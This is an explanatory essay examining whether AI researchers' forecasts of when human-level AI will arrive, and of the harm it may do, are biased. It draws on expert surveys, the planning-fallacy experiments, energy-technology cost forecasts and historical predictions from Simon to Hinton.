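# Biases in AI researchers' forecasts of AI progress

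## What AI researchers forecast, and what counts as bias

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when machines will be able to do some kind of work, or of what will happen to people once they can. AI researchers have made such forecasts for decades, and officials and journalists rely on them, partly because they have few alternatives. Researchers who answered a large survey in October 2023 estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more. How seriously to take such figures depends partly on whether they are biased. A bias is an error that goes in the same direction across many forecasts or many forecasters.

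### The charge

Critics usually make two complaints about people who build AI. The first is that they play down the harm AI may do because they are reluctant to judge their own work morally wrong. The second is that they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, sooner than they should.

AI Impacts, a research project that studies when human-level AI may arrive, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who start out hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field. It concludes that experts as a group will tend to underestimate the time remaining, even if none of them is dishonest or careless, and that AGI specialists will do so even more. AI Impacts puts the size of the effect at decades.

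A harsher version of the timing complaint concerns the leaders of AI companies. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes these leaders as selected for being bullish and as having reasons to hype their work and raise funds. But the same review finds that published AI researchers as a whole have expected slower progress than actually occurred. The timing complaint may therefore apply to company leaders but not to published researchers in general, so it matters which group a critic means by "AI researchers".

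Careful versions of the moral complaint are harder to find. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* comes close. It says that developers may want profit or power, or may sincerely want to bring people the benefits of AI, and that either motive could lead them to press on despite serious risks or to underestimate those risks. But that passage is about people deciding whether to build AI systems, not the thousands of academics who fill in surveys. Blunter versions appear in comment sections, where one reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, without offering data, described people as "severely biased to underestimate the negative externalities of the thing they are doing".

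Another reader, commenting on *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, a post about survey answers on AI risk, made a similar-sounding accusation. The reader thinks almost all machine-learning researchers understand that they might be on the wrong side but carry on anyway, perhaps out of curiosity or for money and status. If that is right, the researchers may be acting wrongly, but this doesn't make their forecasts biased. The bias that matters for reading a survey is putting the danger too low, and a researcher who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and then goes back to work has not shown it.

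Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the opposite possibility, that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm.

### Where the forecasts come from

The oldest source of forecasts is public statements, such as a remark in an interview or a date in a book. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI as of 2018, of very mixed quality. Such a collection can skew toward early dates even if overall opinion does not. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* illustrates this with ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect AI before 2050 mention it, but the others have no reason to, so a collection of public predictions leaves them out.

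Surveys avoid this by asking everyone the same questions, including people who would never have volunteered a date. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, the earliest from 1972. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which was sent to authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Its organisers see little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommend treating them as rough estimates.

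The main standing panel, which asks for forecasts repeatedly, is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It polls experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. As 80,000 Hours points out, it is unclear whether that skill carries over to long-range questions about a new technology, and many superforecasters know little about AI.

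Finally, some forecasts come from AI companies' announcements. Company leaders can see systems that nobody outside the company has seen, which is an advantage, but they also have the most to gain from being believed.

These sources disagree widely. 80,000 Hours compared the years by which different groups saw a 25% chance of AGI: 2026 for company leaders in January 2025, about 2032 for the published researchers in the 2023 survey, and the late 2040s for a group of superforecasters questioned in 2022, before ChatGPT. The comparison is loose because the groups forecast different things at different times.

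### What the terms mean

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually expressed as the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance. But people use "predict" in more than one way. AI Impacts notes that one person may name the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another names the year when it seems almost certain. If someone sees a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2080, either year could be published as her prediction, and a reader who found both might think she had changed her mind.

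"AGI" has no agreed definition. The forecasting site Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours argues that this definition is both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so AI might be able to do most remote work before it meets the conditions. The conditions also omit long projects and new scientific insight, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

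ESPAI uses two terms of its own. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, counts high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved once machines, with no human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is achieved when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents are to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to set aside work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

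Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's three points and average the curves. The survey's timeline is the year at which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

### Bias and scatter

Forecasts can miss in two ways. They may scatter, some too early and some too late, or they may share a lean. Suppose the event happens in year *T*, and forecaster *i* says

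$$x_i = T + b + e_i$$

where *b* is the bias that everyone shares and *e* is that person's own error, which averages zero across people and has a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*. If the individual errors are independent, then averaging *n* forecasts leaves *b* untouched and cuts the variance of the rest from *s*² to *s*²/*n*. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

$$\text{mean squared error} = \frac{s^2}{n} + b^2$$

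With a scatter of 20 years and a shared bias of 10 years (invented figures, and the scatter is probably on the low side, since some respondents name dates within a few years and others dates centuries away), the sum works out like this:

| Forecasters (*n*) | Scatter term (*s*²/*n*) | Bias term (*b*²) | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 22.4 years |
| 10 | 40 | 100 | 11.8 years |
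| 100 | 4 | 100 | 10.2 years |
| 2,778 | 0.14 | 100 | 10.0 years |

The last row has as many people as the 2023 ESPAI. Increasing the number of forecasters from one to ten halves the error, but increasing it from a hundred to nearly three thousand barely reduces it. Five forecasters with the same scatter and no bias would have a typical error of 8.9 years, which is smaller than the whole crowd's. Reporting the median instead of the average makes the result less sensitive to extreme answers, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by the middle of the group.

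This is why a narrow margin of error around a survey result is weak reassurance, since it measures how well the survey captured what researchers think and has no bearing on whether they are right. The margin around the HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn against reading that as growing agreement. Their larger sample let them estimate the average opinion more precisely, but the opinions themselves had not converged.

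The formula assumes independent errors, but researchers read the same papers and see the same demonstrations. If their individual errors have a correlation of ρ, the average keeps an extra squared error of about ρ*s*² however many people answer. With a scatter of 20 years, a correlation of just 0.1 adds 40 to the squared error, equivalent to an error of a little over six years. In any single year, this shared error looks exactly like bias. 80,000 Hours judges that ChatGPT surprised researchers about as much as everyone else when it appeared in late 2022. In the next ESPAI, the forecast for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in the one before. One episode cannot show whether the earlier respondents were biased or had all missed the same news. Over many questions and years, shared surprises should cause errors in both directions, whereas a bias should keep its direction.

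### Why bias is hard to prove

Measuring *b* directly requires *T*, but there is no agreement that AGI, HLMI or FAOL has arrived. Even an agreed arrival in 2060 would not by itself show that a person who gave a 50% chance by 2047 was wrong, because she also gave a 50% chance of a later date.

One response is to ask about people's opinions instead of the event itself. LEAP did this with scenarios of AI progress by asking its forecasters what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario best matched the state of the world. This question can be resolved, but the forecasts are easy to misreport. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute changed its report after criticism. It had first given 23% as the probability of the "rapid" scenario itself. The Institute now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say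 that this scenario fits best by 2030.

Otherwise researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as inconsistent answers. Occupations consist of tasks, so when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they should already or soon be able to do every job that way (FAOL). Yet the 2023 respondents put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116. At least one of those dates is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which, so it can't establish whether AI researchers' forecasts tend to be too early or too late.

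Comparing groups has a similar limit. If experts and superforecasters differ, at least one group is mistaken, but the cause may be a difference in knowledge rather than bias. The results also don't always fit the complaint about timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in spring 2026 LEAP's members forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Agreement between experts and laypeople also proves little, because laypeople may have got their views from experts, as AI Impacts points out.

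The best evidence comes from short-range forecasts that can be scored. The same LEAP members also forecast the length of task that AI could complete at that 80% success rate by the end of 2026, on the benchmark kept by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and all three groups gave medians between 3 and 4 hours. The result will show whether these forecasts were too high or too low, and by how much. But the same error may not carry over to forecasts of AGI, because someone can underestimate next year's progress on software benchmarks and still expect AI to master the last jobs that machines cannot do too soon.

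### Timing and harm

Researchers also forecast how much harm AI will do, and the same motive can push those forecasts in a different direction from their forecasts of when AI advances will arrive.

A founder who needs investors gains if AGI looks both close and safe, so he has a financial incentive to forecast an earlier arrival and less harm. A researcher who is uneasy about her work could feel better by deciding that disaster is unlikely, or that AGI is so far off that the problem belongs to someone else. The second choice would make her timeline longer, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the timing complaint. Someone whose career is in preventing AI disasters has some reason to find the danger both near and large. These are guesses about motives, and they don't show that anyone's forecast has moved. But because the possible biases run in different directions, the claim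 that "AI researchers are biased" is too vague to test until someone says which forecast is off and in which direction.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also affect forecasts of harm. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. If two people both put the second number at 5%, but one thinks arrival is 80% likely and the other 40%, their overall estimates will be 4% and 2%. 80,000 Hours also says that an earlier arrival would probably make the outcome worse, because people would have less time to solve the safety problems. A forecaster who expects advanced AI too soon can therefore overestimate the risk of harm without any moral motive.

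Forecasts of harm are much the harder of the two to check. A forecaster who puts the chance of human extinction this century at 5% and one who puts it at 0.01% both expect humanity to survive, so survival would do little to show whose estimate was better. The estimates also vary widely. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith collected reviews in 2021 of his report on AI systems that seek power, the reviewers' probabilities of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. That gap could reflect alarm among the experts or complacency among the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figures are not very firm either. Carlsmith later got estimates from a group of them whose median began at 0.3%, and after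 they had worked as a team and debated the question, their combined forecast was 1%.

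## Reasons to expect bias, and evidence from other fields

Researchers who work specifically on AGI have tended to predict it sooner than other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared public predictions made since 2000 and found that the two groups' median dates for human-level AI were 18 years apart. About 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. ("Optimistic" in this literature means expecting fast progress, whether or not the progress is welcome.)

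Grace considers three explanations for why AGI researchers predict early dates for AGI. They may be overoptimistic about their own project, people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to go into AGI research, or people close to the work may know something that others have yet to learn. In the last case, the early dates are not biased.

She asked whether the shape of the predictions could show which explanation was right. Overoptimism about one's own project might shrink every predicted waiting time by the same fraction, such as half. Selection would make the AGI researchers look like the most optimistic part of the AI group, and better knowledge might produce a narrower band of dates. But all three would give similar curves that roughly fit the data, so other predictions are needed to tell them apart.

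### Why forecasts might be too early

A chief executive who needs investors might announce an earlier date than he believes, in which case his private forecast could still be sound. Or wanting an early date might change what he believes. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. He might accept a promising result at once but look hard for flaws in a disappointing one, and so discard more of the bad news without lying. An anonymous survey should remove the deliberate exaggeration but not the motivated reasoning.

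Competition for grants can favour early dates even when every applicant is honest. Suppose twenty teams make rough estimates of when their methods will succeed. A funder who wants quick results will tend to pick teams whose estimates were too early, so the funded projects will run late on average. Applicants who notice which proposals get funded then have a reason to exaggerate. Competition for status works similarly where bold claims attract attention, although it would favour caution in a department that looks down on such claims.

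The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named it in 1979, distinguished the details of a task from the record of how long similar tasks took. Someone planning a project estimates the time for each step and adds up the estimates. She usually imagines the steps going well, and she leaves no time for problems she can't foresee. This should affect an AGI timeline only to the extent that the forecaster expects her own project to reach AGI first. It applies much more to someone at a lab trying to build AGI than to a computer-vision professor asked when machines will perform surgery.

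Optimists may also be more likely to enter the field. If this explains why researchers predict early dates, new researchers should already predict early dates when they arrive.

### Why forecasts might be too late

Funders have lost interest in AI more than once after researchers' promises failed. A researcher who remembers this may think an early date is riskier for her reputation than a late one, because colleagues can remind her of a failed ten-year forecast, but she will probably have retired before anyone can check a fifty-year one. This should affect signed statements more than anonymous answers.

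Specialists also know in detail what current systems can't do. They can list the unsolved problems but not the solutions, so each problem may seem to need its own breakthrough. If one general method solves several of them, the specialists' forecast dates will be too late. The planning fallacy, however, tends to make people equally close to the work forecast dates that are too early.

Finally, forecasters may extend a straight line when progress is accelerating. Suppose that a measure of ability doubles every *d* years, but a forecaster assumes that it will keep rising by the same amount as in the last *d* years. The time needed to reach *k* times today's level is then

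$$t_{\text{actual}} = d\,\log_2 k \qquad\text{but}\qquad t_{\text{forecast}} = 2d\,(k-1)$$

The factor of 2 appears because the last doubling added only half of today's level. With a doubling time of one year, a tenfold improvement takes 3.3 years if exponential growth continues, but the straight-line forecast is 18 years. If growth levels off, however, extending the exponential curve gives a forecast that is too early.

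Experts have both underestimated and overestimated epidemics. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that deaths and infections by the end of the year were substantially higher than most experts had predicted, though experts still did better than laypeople. The 2014 Ebola outbreak was less severe than experts had predicted.

| Mechanism | Likely error in the timeline | What we should see if it is at work |
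|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration for investors | Too early | The same person gives later dates anonymously than in public |
| Motivated reasoning about money | Too early | People with a bigger stake give earlier dates than equally informed people, even anonymously |
| Competition for grants and status | Usually too early | Winning proposals promise faster results than losing ones, then run late |
| Planning fallacy | Too early | People are too optimistic about their own projects but not about other people's |
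| Optimists choosing the field | Too early | New researchers hold early dates before they join |
| Fear of being accused of hype | Too late | Signed forecasts are later than anonymous ones |
| Close knowledge of unsolved problems | Too late | Specialists give later dates for their own subfield than other researchers do |
| Straight-line extrapolation | Too late if progress accelerates | Forecasts fall further behind the longer their range |
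| Better information | None | Specialists score better, and outsiders later move towards their dates |

### Forecasts of one's own work

The experimental evidence is strongest for the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies with psychology students. In the first, 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis predicted when they would submit it. Those who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. The researchers also asked the students to predict a date assuming everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date.

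The predictions were still informative, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew about the bias could have made fairly accurate predictions by adding three weeks to each student's estimate.

The students' predictions seem to have been sincere, rather than attempts to look good or dates they only hoped to meet. In the second study, Buehler and colleagues told some participants that they would check the predictions against the results, and these participants were just as overoptimistic as the others. For academic work, participants were on average 74% sure of finishing on time but did so in only 37% of cases. So people can be sincerely too optimistic about their own work even with no investors to please. When a founder gives an early date, it is therefore hard to tell whether money influenced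 it.

The third study recorded what students said as they made their predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about what might go wrong, and 1% about past problems. This is some evidence against the idea that people close to a project dwell on its obstacles, at least when they have to finish it themselves.

In the fourth study, students predicted when they would complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. On average, they finished 1.3 days later than predicted. Describing past assignments beforehand made little difference. But when students also had to work out what date their usual habits implied, and write a plausible story in which they finished then, the average error fell to 0.1 days. Individual predictions were no more accurate, though, and the typical miss was still about two days, because some students were now too pessimistic.

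In the last study, other students predicted when the participants from the fourth study would finish. The observers' predictions were 1.7 days too late on average, while the participants' own predictions had been 1.3 days too early. Observers thought about past performance and possible obstacles much more often, but this didn't make them more accurate. If an outsider expects AGI later than the people building it do, the outsider could be the one who is wrong.

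*Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, lists replications with personal, academic and work tasks. It is less clear how far the result extends to forecasts of AGI. A student can check how long earlier theses took, but there is no comparable set of completed AGI projects. Most people who answer AI surveys are also not forecasting a project of their own.

### Experts on their own subjects

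Delphi studies are a closer parallel to the AI surveys. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. Several governments have used these studies to plan technology policy. Austria's study had about 250 experts on panels and around 3,200 survey respondents, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003).

In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) analysed the Austrian study of 1998 and a German one of 1993. Respondents who rated their own knowledge more highly were more optimistic. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than those in academia or public administration. Tichy attributes this optimism to the experts' involvement in their subjects and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to build an innovation and bring it into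 use.

This is roughly what we would expect from the financial mechanism, and the opposite of what we would expect if close knowledge of unsolved problems were the main influence. But a difference between groups does not show which group was right. Tichy (2001) explains in *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* that the Austrian study sought markets that the country could dominate within 15 years. Most of that period still lay ahead in 2002, so the optimists in business could still have turned out to be better informed.

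Two details also make the result harder to apply to AGI. The optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations, and AGI would be an extremely pioneering one. Some of the optimism also concerned how quickly innovations would spread, whereas ESPAI respondents are told to consider only whether something is feasible.

*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared researchers' forecasts of replications with the results. Researchers were more optimistic about work in their own area, where 63% of their forecasts gave a replication at least a 75% chance of success, compared with 51% of their forecasts outside it. They were apparently no better at judging work in their own area. Their average Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) was 0.61 there and 0.52 elsewhere, though that difference could be chance, since its 95% interval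 runs from −0.01 to 0.15.

### Forecasts of energy costs

Energy experts have mostly made the opposite mistake. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from expert elicitations, in which specialists give a range of possible values and say how likely they are. The rest came from simple statistical models, which assumed that costs fall either as more of a technology is deployed (Wright's law) or steadily over time (Moore's law).

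Expert and model-based forecasts of technology costs both underestimated progress. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre involved in the work, reports that the median forecasts were above the real cost for five of the six technologies. The models' medians were usually closer to the real cost than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained it much more often.

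Motives can't explain why the statistical models were wrong in the same direction as the experts. Meng and colleagues think the cause was probably a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. They also warn that the technologies are correlated and that the comparison covers at most ten years. The five misses may therefore come from one surprise that affected all the technologies. As with ChatGPT, such a surprise would look just like bias.

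Most experts surveyed in 2015 did not expect the cost of onshore wind power to fall nearly as fast as it did. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that onshore wind had a learning rate of 35–46% over about five years, meaning that its cost fell by that percentage each time total deployment doubled. This was two to four times the long-term rate, so extending the historical trend would not have helped the experts much. Three doublings reduce the cost by 39% at a learning rate of 15%, and by 78% at a rate of 40%.

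Not all studies of expert forecasts find pessimism. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts are often inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside their ranges too often. This means the ranges are too narrow, but not necessarily too high or too low. The way researchers collect forecasts can also affect the estimates. *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions* (Diaz Anadon, Liu and colleagues) combined five studies of solar costs with 66 experts and found more optimistic estimates in face-to-face interviews. Perhaps experts like to sound hopeful in front of an interviewer, but the interviews may have differed in other ways.

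Predictions of individual breakthroughs have fared worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* covers 40 breakthroughs predicted by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, of which only four exceeded $10 billion in sales. That is a high threshold, and some of the others may still reach it. The paper suggests the magazine did badly because nobody held it to account, although the students in the planning-fallacy experiments did no better when they knew someone would check their predictions.

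These results may differ because the forecasters faced different types of question. Solar panels and wind turbines were already on sale, and the experts were forecasting how fast a growing industry would improve. The magazine was picking unproven inventions. Forecasting next year's score on an AI benchmark is more like the first task, while a founder's forecast of when his company will build AGI is more like the second. This could be one reason why a researcher's errors in forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to forecasts of AGI.

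### Is a motive evidence of error?

A forecaster's motive shows only that the forecast could be distorted, though critics often conclude from it that the forecast is wrong. Wind specialists, for example, presumably have reasons to want wind power to look cheap. Yet anyone who had raised the specialists' cost forecasts in 2015 to correct for this would have made them less accurate.

Finding a motive for a forecast is also weak evidence that the forecast is biased, because someone who has already decided it is wrong can nearly always find one. If a timeline seems too early, a critic can point to fundraising, and if it seems too late, to fear of being accused of hype.

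A forecaster's incentives matter because readers often can't check the forecast themselves. When a chief executive says that unreleased systems put AGI within five years, outsiders who haven't seen those systems must decide how far to trust him, and it would be naive to ignore what he has to gain.

This reply is right, but it justifies less than critics tend to assume. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years, and that the executive would announce that AGI was this close with 80% probability if it was true and 20% if it was false. The announcement should then raise the reader's estimate to 50%. If the executive's need for investors meant he would make the announcement 60% of the time even when it was false, and still 80% of the time when it was true, the estimate should rise only to 25%. If he was equally likely to make it either way, the estimate should stay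 at 20%.

A motive can make the announcement useless as evidence, but it can't by itself lower the reader's estimate below 20%. The reader could infer "He is raising money, so AGI must be far away" only if executives were less likely to make such announcements when AGI was close.

The discount should also shrink when the executive gives reasons that others can check. If he publishes a test that outsiders can repeat, they don't have to trust him about the result, although he may have published only his best one. A date later than his investors would like deserves more weight too, because it goes against his financial interest.

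## Public predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

### The founders' predictions

In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes how much the two men expected within about ten years. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion in that time, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

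Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people often exaggerate them. In 1960, for example, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but he also expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, which also requires machines to be cheaper than people. The prediction failed on either reading, because machines in 1980 couldn't do all the work that people could do at any price.

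Marvin Minsky, another founder, was 33 when he said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The "may" makes this hard to score. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

Marvin Minsky may not have made his most notorious prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is unreliable in other ways. For example, it calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

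The mathematician I. J. Good moved his predicted date back over time. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, 24 years later.

Simon, Minsky and Good may not have been typical. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers don't mention timing, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The typical researcher was therefore far more cautious than Simon, but more than half still expected such computers by 2022.

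The main archive of predictions of human-level AI contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Investment in AI grew rapidly in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Many researchers remembered the earlier failures and were wary of repeating them.

### Hinton and the radiologists

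Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known failed prediction of the deep-learning period at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage didn't object, and that he found the argument compelling himself.

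Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists but still too few, and following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

Gans separates the advice from the prediction behind it, that AI would take over reading scans. Hinton knew a lot about image recognition but much less about hospitals. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gave two reasons for his mistake. Cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student who disliked people and only interpreted images. Gans estimates that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.

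The narrower prediction was closer to right, but it was still too early. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* reports that some AI tools now read certain images at least as well as qualified radiologists. But most of these tools look for one condition in one type of image. On a 200-case test described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident*, radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 AI models scored 758. The models were general-purpose, so a specialised tool might do better on the condition it was built for. Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026) reports that Hinton now calls his forecast "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

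His error was large, but a single forecast can't show a bias. Famous failures are also a poor sample, because people rarely find an overly cautious prediction embarrassing enough to repeat years later.

### An archive of 95 predictions

A better sample would include forgotten predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, paid two researchers to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*.

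Armstrong first had to turn each prediction into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the author gave a 50% chance. He did not adjust the date if the prediction was about something slightly below human level or far above it. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because they could describe either a range or a deadline. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong says that he included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207 but no longer stood by it.

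AI Impacts points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could date the two predictions 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that predictions of human-level AI clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that this range suits researchers, because AI that is 20 years away is close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong until late in their careers.

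They called the clustering weak evidence, which seems right, because someone can honestly keep predicting AI in about 20 years. Suppose a researcher thinks a breakthrough has a 3% chance in any given year. The chance that it hasn't happened after *t* years is 0.97 to the power *t*, which falls to one half after about 23 years. If ten years pass without a breakthrough and she still believes in the 3%, her new forecast will again be about 23 years. She might deserve criticism for learning nothing in those ten years, but the repeated forecast isn't a sign that she is protecting her reputation.

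Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was. If people were choosing dates to fit their own lifetimes, older people should have predicted AI sooner.

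### Two mistakes in the analysis

A spreadsheet error produced the paper's most damaging claim, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that AI researchers know nothing useful about timing. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

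Armstrong then counted the predictions again using four groups from AI Impacts. The table combines his percentages with figures for predictions since 2000 from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. His percentages seem to include some older predictions.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
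| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The clustering is much stronger among AGI researchers and futurists than among other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show that any group's predictions are accurate.

The second mistake was in the reasoning. Armstrong and Sotala compared 15 failed predictions with the rest, found that they looked alike, and suspected that the newer predictions had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2011 six of the nine predictions have failed: all three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. People's habits never changed, but the failures average 17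 years and the full set averages 20, because short predictions fail first. So if failed predictions look the same as the full set, people's habits have probably changed.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar numbers of years until human-level AI. But all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1 in 64 times. This is consistent with a few of the field's founders being overoptimistic, but six predictions is a very small sample.

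The later predictions are also less varied than they look. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and some badly collected entries, which left 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had ties to the futurists and had created the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people with different social connections would have found quite different predictions.

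### How selection makes a field optimistic

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It rests on 29 predictions, and the "about 85%" of AGI researchers who were more optimistic than the median AI researcher were 11 people out of 13. If the groups didn't really differ, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would happen about one time in 25. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers' predictions were simply older.

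Selection could produce such a gap even if everyone reasons well. Suppose that people's private timelines follow a normal curve with a mean (μ) of 40 years and a standard deviation (σ) of 20, and that only the more optimistic half goes into AI. The mean timeline in the field is then

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = 40 - 20 \times 0.798 \approx 24 \text{ years}$$

Nobody has changed their mind, but people in the field expect AI 16 years sooner than the population they came from. Their forecasts also vary less, with a standard deviation of only 12 years. An outsider might mistake this agreement for a consensus based on evidence.

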